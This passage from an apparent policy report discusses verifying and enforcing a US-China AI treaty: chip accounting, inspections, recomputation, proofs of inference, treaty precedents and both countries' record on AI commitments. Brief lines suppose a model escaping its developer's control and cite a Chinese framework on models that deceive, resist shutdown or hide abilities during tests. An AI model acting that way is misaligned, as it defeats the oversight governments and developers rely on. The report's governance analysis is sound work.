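The gap would matter a great deal under the treaty that MIRI researchers drafted, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly the rate of an H100, the 10,000 missing chips could reach that limit in three days. Even 960 chips could reach it in a month, so the accounts would have to be accurate to about 0.1% to rule out a month-long secret run.

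Scher and colleagues would therefore combine supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with intelligence, monitoring of electricity use, inspections at short notice and whistleblowers. Ten thousand chips of this kind draw more than ten megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. The proposal's limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster would also help, because 16 of these chips running at the same speed would take about five years to reach the ceiling. A cheat would have to link some 60 such clusters to finish in a month, and each extra site would raise the risk of detection.

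Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres to count the chips and check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Traffic between chips is one clue, because chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data as they update the same parameters, while chips that answer customers can work in small, separate groups. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors at first have continuous physical access, much like the access some arms treaties give at weapons sites. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later replace many of the visits.

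The dilemma is sharpest with permanent inspectors, because someone who spends months in a data centre will learn how the operator arranges its machines and perhaps what it is working on. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal, but accept them because they think racing to superintelligence is worse. A government that disagrees will probably find permanent inspectors hard to accept. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check the ban on dangerous research.

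### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Some newer methods would let a computer do the sensitive part. One of them, recomputation, could work like this:

1. Inspectors attach devices to the data centre's network that record a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving the chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them.
2. The operator declares which model it ran and on what tasks, and stores the full data.
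3. Inspectors choose some of the recorded tasks at random.
4. A separate group of machines, which both sides trust, repeats those tasks with the declared model and compares the results with the record.

If 1% of the operator's tasks are forbidden, a sample of 300 tasks has about a 95% chance of including at least one forbidden task. The inspectors learn only whether the results match. The method fails if some traffic bypasses the recording devices or if the operator has tampered with them.

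The trusted machines are the difficult part. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a mutually verified data centre, which can run computations without exposing private data, and narrow-purpose verification hardware inside ordinary data centres. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, they conclude that states could verify rules for data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are less hopeful about mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

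A cryptographic proof removes the need for trusted machines. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers published a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its parameters. The provider can then prove, for each response, that this exact model generated it. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the parameters.

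An institute that tested the hypothetical water-plant model and recorded its fingerprint could later ask for proofs that customers were getting the same version. The proofs can't show that the model is safe or that the company has no stronger one elsewhere.

These proofs also add a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A large service could not prove every response at that rate. If inspectors asked for proofs of one response in a hundred, chosen at random afterwards, the operator's computing bill would still rise by 70–95%. Proving one in ten thousand would add less than 1%, and might be enough to catch a company that had switched models for all its customers.

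| Method | What it can confirm | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state or developer is prepared to put its name to | In use under some national laws; no international duty |
| Chip accounting | Roughly how many chips nobody has declared | Designed; sales and customs records exist, but no shared system |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips are present and broadly what they do | Designed; no agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other |
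| Recomputation | That the operator ran the tasks and model it declared | Small pilots |
| Cryptographic proof of responses | That a particular model produced a response | Working prototype, too costly for routine use |
| Controls on the chips | Whether chips are training or running models | Designed for this purpose, but not in use between states |
| Mutually verified data centre | Claims about private data that neither side will hand over | Designed |

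The pilots are still far from a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a recomputation system the company is building around a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has a commercial interest in this work. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed on H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the results more credible. But a rack in a friendly laboratory is much easier to monitor than a vast data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

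### A trial that would measure both risks

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that governments can find out whether AI inspections can work by estimating, for each level of access, how likely inspectors are to catch a violation and how much they would learn that a rival could use. Most of the technical work so far has concentrated on catching violations.

A trial could measure both how many violations inspectors catch and how much of the operator's training method they expose. An operator would run a hundred training jobs in a test data centre, ten of which break an agreed rule. Inspectors would try to find the ten, first with only declarations and power readings, then with recomputation, and finally with full access to documents and staff. A separate team of engineers would then study everything the inspectors had seen and try to reconstruct the training method. If recomputation caught nine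 of the ten and the engineers recovered nothing useful, governments would have a workable level of access to negotiate. If inspectors could catch the violations only by exposing the method, a treaty that needed such inspections would probably fail, and governments would do better to limit things they can monitor from outside, such as the number and size of data centres.

The United States and China could start with the easier case of open-weight models. Each could choose one of its own, and both could run the same tests on both models and exchange the results. Neither country would reveal much, because anyone can already download the models. If their results differed, engineers could work out why before anything secret was at stake. If either government refused even this, its objection would have little to do with protecting the models' secrets.

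## What makes a powerful state comply once it has joined?

Suppose American officials learn that a model has escaped its developer's control and wait a week before warning China, although a treaty gives them 24 hours. Inspectors later confirm the delay without seeing any company secrets. China then has to decide how to respond, and political scientists have long disagreed about how effective punishment is.

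### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then follow the rules out of habit and a sense of legal duty, since constantly reconsidering every commitment would take too much time. Chayes and Chayes admit that they can't prove this with statistics. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no sensible way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

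When a state falls short, they look first for unclear wording, lack of capacity or a need for more time. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, allowed the Soviet Union to build certain radars only on the "periphery" of its territory. It put some as far as 400 kilometres inland, and the United States did not react. The next one, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private behaviour. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests, but cutting sulphur emissions means changing what power companies and drivers do. AI treaties would have the same difficulty.

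Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend reporting, technical and financial help, and better ways to settle disputes about what a treaty means. They think sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and may not work.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think this is because most treaties require little. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes, only because it now plays easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler. The SALT II arms treaty was easy to comply with partly because it let both superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

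In one example, two countries each charge 100% tariffs. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, each country can deter cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

Both sides of the debate have used the example of oil tankers. Governments at first limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. From 1978 they required separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors could check for these in port and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was clearer and easier to check, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but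 Downs and colleagues can point to the detentions as evidence that enforcement mattered.

Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for noncompliance by the United States or China, which have the experts and money to regulate a few dozen developers. Unclear wording is a more plausible excuse, given how vaguely the two governments have defined a serious AI incident. Compliance is harder to secure when the duty is clear and the government can carry it out but finds it burdensome.

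### Five agreements

| Agreement | Members | Main duty | Checks | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | About 190 states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty; more than 140 with the Additional Protocol in force | States without nuclear weapons declare all nuclear material; the Protocol adds wider declarations | Inspections; under the Protocol, access at 24 hours' notice, or two at a site already under inspection | Report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Six states reported since 1991 |
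| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 states | Declare and destroy chemical weapons | Routine inspections; challenge inspections at any member's request | Loss of rights; referral to the UN | About 72,000 declared tonnes destroyed by 2023; no challenge inspections in the first 28 years |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 38 countries and two regional bodies; over 200 jurisdictions follow its standards | 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing | Review by experts from other countries | Public listing; for the worst cases, financial countermeasures | More than 100 jurisdictions listed, of which more than 80 had reformed and left by late 2024 |
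| Montreal Protocol | 197 countries and the EU | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Annual data reports | Loss of rights for members; trade bans for outsiders | About 98% of the chemicals phased out |
| China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) | 143 members when China joined in 2001; 166 now | Lower tariffs and open markets, with extra duties for China | Eight annual reviews and a final one; dispute panels | Retaliation that the WTO authorises | Average tariff down from about 15% to 10%; around 50 complaints against China |

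### Exempting the nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the least of its most powerful members. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, including the United States and China, don't have to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only a few.

The Agency's members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. China brought a version into force in 2002, but it mainly covers nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The American version, in force since 2009, lets the United States exclude any activity it judges to have direct national security significance.

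The Security Council has penalised states other than the five recognised nuclear powers, imposing several rounds of sanctions on Iran from 2006. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later, and any of the five nuclear powers can veto sanctions. An AI treaty on the same model would send inspectors to Brazil and Kazakhstan but let the United States and China choose which of their data centres inspectors may see.

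### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention formally treats all its members alike. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors should get inside within 108 hours of reaching the country, although the host may cover equipment or switch off computers to protect unrelated secrets.

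The US Congress weakened the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The law has never mattered in practice, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. Britain did not request one even after a Russian nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018. A government that requests an inspection risks facing a request in return, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it.

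The United States and Russia both missed the deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons stocks. The United States finished in 2023, 16 years after the original date, after struggling with technology and local opposition. The other members extended the deadlines and asked for reports, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend for a state that is trying to comply. Syria deliberately violated the treaty by using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but members did not suspend its vote until 2021. Russia lost its seat on the executive council in an election in 2023. Both penalties were mild, but Russia's shows that a vote by the whole membership can penalize a state that has a veto at the UN.

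### Listing everyone except the largest economies

The FATF has no treaty and no inspectors with legal powers, but its public lists harm the economies of the countries on them. Banks become wary of a listed country, and the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Most listed countries change their laws and get off the list. The FATF has even listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa.

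The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, has never listed the United States or China. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. The criticism may have helped, since Congress passed a law in 2021 that required millions of companies to report their owners. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies. Listing works by making banks wary of doing business with a country, and few banks could treat the United States that way because they all use the dollar. A blacklist of states that hide dangerous AI would have a similar weakness, because most countries need American or Chinese models and chips more than either country needs their approval.

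### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The Montreal Protocol combined help with penalties. Members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and a fund was set up in 1990 to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay.

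The early record supports both theories. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs, the main group of chemicals involved. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, as Chayes and Chayes point out. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaty at first demanded little of the main polluters, which had already made most of their cuts before ratification. The required cut in CFCs later rose from 50% to a complete phase-out, but both the money and the trade measures were in place by then, so it is hard to say which did more to secure compliance.

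The best evidence about a powerful member came later, in 2018, when scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. The other members imposed no penalty. Their evidence came from air samples taken outside China, which the Chinese government could not block. China gave up little by stopping a few foam makers, and it might have been slower to act against a leading AI developer.

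### China's special terms at the WTO

China spent 15 years negotiating its entry to the WTO and accepted duties that most members did not have. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges of Chinese goods, and they reviewed China's progress every year for eight years. In return, China gained secure access to foreign markets. Before it joined, the US Congress could debate every year whether to raise tariffs on China.

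After joining the WTO, China cut its tariffs as promised and usually changed a measure when a panel ruled against it. For example, it dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case over them in 2014. Progress was slower where the rules were vague or the government had ways to favour local firms. China lost a case on electronic payments in 2012, but American Express had to wait until 2020 for a licence to clear local payments. In 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on these terms. Other members had the most leverage before China joined, and the yearly reviews afterwards could not make up for its loss.

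Downs and colleagues see the WTO as evidence that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Its predecessor authorised retaliation only once, partly because the accused country could veto it. The WTO authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

The threat of retaliation has worked on the United States. In 2003 the EU won a WTO ruling against American steel tariffs and prepared $2.2 billion in duties on goods from politically important states, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. When Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies, Washington kept the subsidies for a time but paid Brazilian farmers $147 million a year to avoid retaliation. But the United States later disabled the system by blocking new judges. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases, though governments that lose can still appeal to it.

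These cases support Downs and colleagues' side of the argument on powerful states and costly duties. Help and clear reporting worked for states that wanted to comply but could not. The United States lifted its steel tariffs because keeping them would have cost it more. China's response on CFC-11 is the main exception, though compliance was cheap in that case.

### What other governments could withhold in AI

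The theory of penalties for outsiders also applies to members, since a member will keep complying if it would lose more than it gains by breaking the rules. In AI, there are four obvious things to withhold from a violator.

| Lever | Who controls it | Hold over China | Hold over the United States | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States, with suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Strong, but already in use | Possible only if the suppliers defied Washington | Not once it has delivered the chips |
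| Cloud computing | Data-centre operators and the states that supply or host them | Strong, and in use since November 2026 | Weak | Yes, within hours |
| Market access | The EU and other large markets | Moderate for companies that sell abroad | Moderate to strong for companies, weak for the government | Yes, though its own customers suffer |
| Access to models | Developers and their governments | Weak, because leading American companies don't serve mainland China | Weak | Yes for closed models; no for open-weight ones |

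### Cutting off access to Anthropic's models

The United States showed how quickly model access can work as a lever when it restricted access to one of its own companies' models. The export controls of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order did not specify the security concerns. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

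Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises.

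Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic offered to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. So within 18 days of imposing the controls, the government had obtained a reporting commitment and an offer of early access, although the executive order of 2 June had made such access voluntary. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests the threat of another shutdown would have hung over the sale. A company with less at stake might have held out longer.

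The episode is good evidence that a government can make a domestic company comply, but it weakens the case for using model access as a reward in an international agreement. Foreign users lost access to the models although neither they nor their governments had broken any rule. If compliance doesn't protect a country from losing access, the threat of losing it gives the country little reason to comply. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

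### The November chip rule

The US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, extended the controls to chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The bureau says the aim is to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

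According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance", to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, whether in one data centre or several linked ones. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that many chips would take about 38 days to reach the training ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, and more than two years to match GPT-4's estimated training compute.

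Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might divert them to China, but it exempts qualifying American companies.

The licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer that let outsiders test every model would need the same licence as one that hid every incident. BIS could reward testing by approving licences for developers that accept it, but its announcement does not mention AI safety. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also handles much of the AI negotiation with China, so the same officials could trade computing power for safety duties.

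### China's draft controls

China is building similar leverage. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

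Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to China's competition with Washington. Both descriptions can be true, because even a routine revision gives officials a new power to refuse exports.

The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. Foreign institutes could therefore probably keep querying a Chinese model, but a developer might need a licence to give them restricted parameters for deeper testing. AsiaOne also reports that technology that is already public would be exempt. These controls would hurt the United States less than American chip controls hurt China, because American companies don't depend on Chinese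 models.

China has more leverage through rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks both governments had suspended their measures. China can evidently do economic harm that Washington takes seriously, but it has used this power to bargain over trade and American export controls.

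### Why a lever used for rivalry makes a poor reward

Suppose access to advanced chips is worth *V* to China and a testing duty costs it *C*. Let *p* be the chance that the United States will restore access if China complies, and *q* the chance that it will do so anyway. The offer gives China a reason to comply only if

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *C*

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 3, compliance must raise the chance of getting the chips by more than 30 percentage points. That is a large increase to expect when the restrictions also serve to keep China behind. Beijing may put *p* at only 40%, because Washington would still want its lead after China had opened its models to testing. It may put *q* at 20%, because presidents also relax controls for other reasons. In December 2025, for instance, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. With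 these estimates, compliance raises the chance by only 20 points, so China does better to refuse testing and wait.

Recent history gives Beijing reasons to keep *p* low. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Anyone offering China relief from chip controls has to explain why the next US president would honour the deal.

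The United States would also have to want to make the offer. Bessent regards an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so in his view, selling chips in exchange for tests would give up the more valuable protection. The United States also can't punish China for hiding an incident by withholding chips it would have withheld anyway.

Rented computing power would make a better reward than chips, because the owner can meter it and switch it off. The United States could license a fixed amount each month to Chinese developers that let a joint team test their models. If testing stopped, the developer would lose the next month's access, and neither side would have risked much. The arrangement would need its own licence category, separate from the trade talks, so that a trade dispute didn't end it. The monthly amount would also have to be large enough to matter to a developer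 and small enough for Washington to tolerate, and it's possible that no amount would meet both conditions.

### What could reach Washington or Beijing

No outside body can fine either government and expect payment, but several weaker forms of enforcement might work.

**Refusing the next agreement.** After American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, the Soviet Union insisted for years that it was legal. The Reagan administration eventually declared that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Relations were improving by then, so the pressure was not the only cause. Still, this kind of penalty can work on a superpower if it wants the next agreement. In AI, if one government sent a warning late, the other could withhold its testing methods or delay further talks until it received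 an explanation. The government imposing the penalty should keep sending its own warnings, since stopping them would add to the danger. If a late warning led to a limited suspension, an explanation and a return to normal, that would be good evidence that the penalty works.

**Penalties at home.** National authorities can already fine developers, and a treaty could require members to use that power when a company hides an incident from foreign governments. Such fines would constrain American companies more reliably than a treaty would constrain the American government, since a president can decline to enforce a treaty and Congress can pass a law that weakens it, as it did with chemical weapons inspections. Convincing evidence that this can work would be an American statute that sets a deadline for warning other countries, or a published Chinese case against a leading developer for concealing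 a risk from foreigners.

Other countries could press a powerful state to comply by controlling access to their markets. Tanker owners fitted new tanks because ports could turn away ships flying any flag. The EU, Japan, India and Brazil could similarly refuse to let companies sell a frontier model without a certificate from a tester they all recognised. Companies would find it harder to abandon a group of markets than a single one. The group would also be a target for American retaliation. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The group would be tested when it refused a certificate to a leading American model and Washington retaliated. If the members held together and the developer fixed the problem, they would have enforced the rule on the United States through its companies. If they quickly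 granted an exception, smaller states would conclude that the rule applied only to them.

**Evidence that a state can't suppress may make it comply.** Air samples taken abroad exposed China's CFC-11 emissions, and anyone can similarly test an open-weight model. Publishing the results costs little and needs no vote. To see whether publication changes behaviour, institutes could compare how Chinese and American developers respond to severe flaws reported by foreign testers with how they respond to those reported by their own governments. A developer delaying a profitable release because of a foreign finding would be much stronger evidence than quick repairs of flaws that are cheap to fix.

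## Have the United States and China kept their commitments on AI?

A government's record on earlier promises is some evidence of whether it would obey a binding AI treaty. In trade, China kept precise promises better than vague ones. On AI, both China and the United States have mostly made vague, voluntary promises, which a government can keep while doing very little. It therefore helps to ask what each promise required, what happened next and how much of this outsiders can check. Companies need a separate assessment, because a developer can publish everything it promised while its government turns against international rules.

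### The American government

The United States made its main promises under President Biden. In Seoul it joined the ministers who recognised governments' role in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models, and six months later it hosted the launch of the Network. At home, a binding 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

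President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three weeks later his government declined to sign the Paris declaration. Declining to sign didn't break an earlier promise, so the revocation is better evidence of how durable an American commitment is. The president's signature alone ended a reporting duty that companies were already subject to.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre remained responsible for testing models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its new mission also included assessing rival countries' models and defending American companies against foreign regulation that the US government considers excessive. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren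 and Guest, 2025) lists uncertainty about the centre's future among the obstacles to Chinese cooperation with the United States. The government has since renamed the centre again.

The centre still tests American models under voluntary agreements and assesses Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. The United States has stayed in the Network, but it seems to have done less there since hosting the launch, and it is missing from the participant lists of two joint tests. No member had promised to join every test, so this didn't break a commitment. Those lists are public, but outsiders can't see most of what the centre learns about unreleased models or know whether it would warn other members of a danger.

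### China's safety association and its regulators

China's closest equivalent to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented on the sidelines of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe and for cooperation to keep AI away from terrorists.

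The association has little power to bring any of this about. Singer and colleagues found from dozens of interviews that its main function was to represent China abroad. It did not test models and showed few signs of taking on domestic duties. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua University. Several months after the launch, according to AI Frontiers, it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. An official from China's state planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear. In 2024 the Communist Party had called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers had expected a body that would test Chinese models.

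Some of the association's members do test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated nine of them medium risk and three low risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so a foreign reader usually can't tell which company has a problem or whether the company fixed it.

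The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more open. In July 2025, it worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used the British institute's testing software, which makes its methods easier for foreigners to check. But it is mainly a research institution, and its framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

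China's binding rules mostly concern content. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that companies must remove unlawful AI-generated material, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities. The index finds no direct link between this duty and catastrophic risks. A separate government framework covers such risks, but the index describes its second version as non-binding guidance.

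Chinese regulators also enforce their rules unevenly, often through short campaigns that focus on a few practices. Local officials may protect companies that bring growth and prestige. Under a national plan to cut air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Cities that compete for AI companies have a similar reason to overlook violations. But China has far fewer frontier AI developers than factories, so Beijing could supervise them directly.

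### How companies carried out the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments offer the most direct comparison, because American and Chinese companies signed the same text. Four companies later joined the original sixteen. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that the signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

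METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories had published a framework by March 2025. A more recent check by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, used evidence up to 3 June 2026 but covered only seven of the twenty signatories.

| Where signatories are based | Signatories | Published a framework by March 2025 | Published by June 2026, among those assessed |
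|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 5 of 5 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 | 0 of 1 |

The two American companies without a framework in March 2025 were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Inflection AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, still had no published framework that November. Of these three, the 2026 check covers only Z.ai. The French developer Mistral had not published a framework either.

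Reports conflict even on whether one company has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai as having published a framework and putting it into practice. The 2026 edition lists the framework as unpublished. The 2025 entry was probably a mistake, since the 2026 entry agrees with the other evidence.

Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder still. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers, but in 2026 it recorded implementation as still in progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for managing risk. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues think this may be natural in such a young field.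 They also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

The Seoul promise also included a pledge not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, which is harder to keep than a promise to publish a framework because it could put a company behind its competitors. According to the 2026 index, the leading American signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. American companies do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos, but such a decision is different from a rule announced in advance.

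Outsiders know about the retreat because the companies publish their policies. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May. Anyone can compare the versions to see what changed. A Chinese developer with no published framework could abandon an internal rule without anyone abroad noticing.

The American companies' advantage is uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have answered the G7's voluntary questionnaire, while Meta and xAI have not. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of an earlier set of promises, which found that companies had done best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Security is also harder for outsiders to check than watermarking.

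### What 17 Chinese companies promised at home

Most Chinese developers did not sign the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. AI Frontiers reports that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments.

The China AI Safety and Development Association presented a slightly expanded version in July 2025, with more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this second version. That is worrying, though a company can decline to sign again and still continue its existing practices.

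The companies have published little about how they carried out their promises. By June 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a full safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's seven reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba each an overall grade of D− and gave DeepSeek a failing grade. Grades for the American companies ranged from C+ for Anthropic to a failing grade for xAI.

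Chinese companies have made some progress since then. According to the index, Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Headlines from autumn 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. Outsiders can at least partly check staged releases and limits on hacking, because these affect what customers can do. A new department is harder to judge until it publishes something or delays a product.

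In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), Chinese industry insiders object to being judged by Western standards and argue that Chinese companies reduce AI's risks in their own way. They have a point, because published frameworks are a form of disclosure that American and British companies developed first, and a Chinese company may give its regulator information that it never publishes. But three Chinese companies did promise to publish, and a confidential report to Beijing can't reassure a foreign government unless Beijing shares it.

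### Serious intent or positioning?

Some of the evidence that China is serious about AI safety comes from its most senior officials. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. In September, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI published the third version of its safety framework, which discusses models that deceive people, resist shutdown or hide their abilities during tests. MIRI wants an international treaty and collected these statements to show that China might agree to one. Even so, the framework is better evidence than a speech to diplomats because it is a technical document for Chinese industry.

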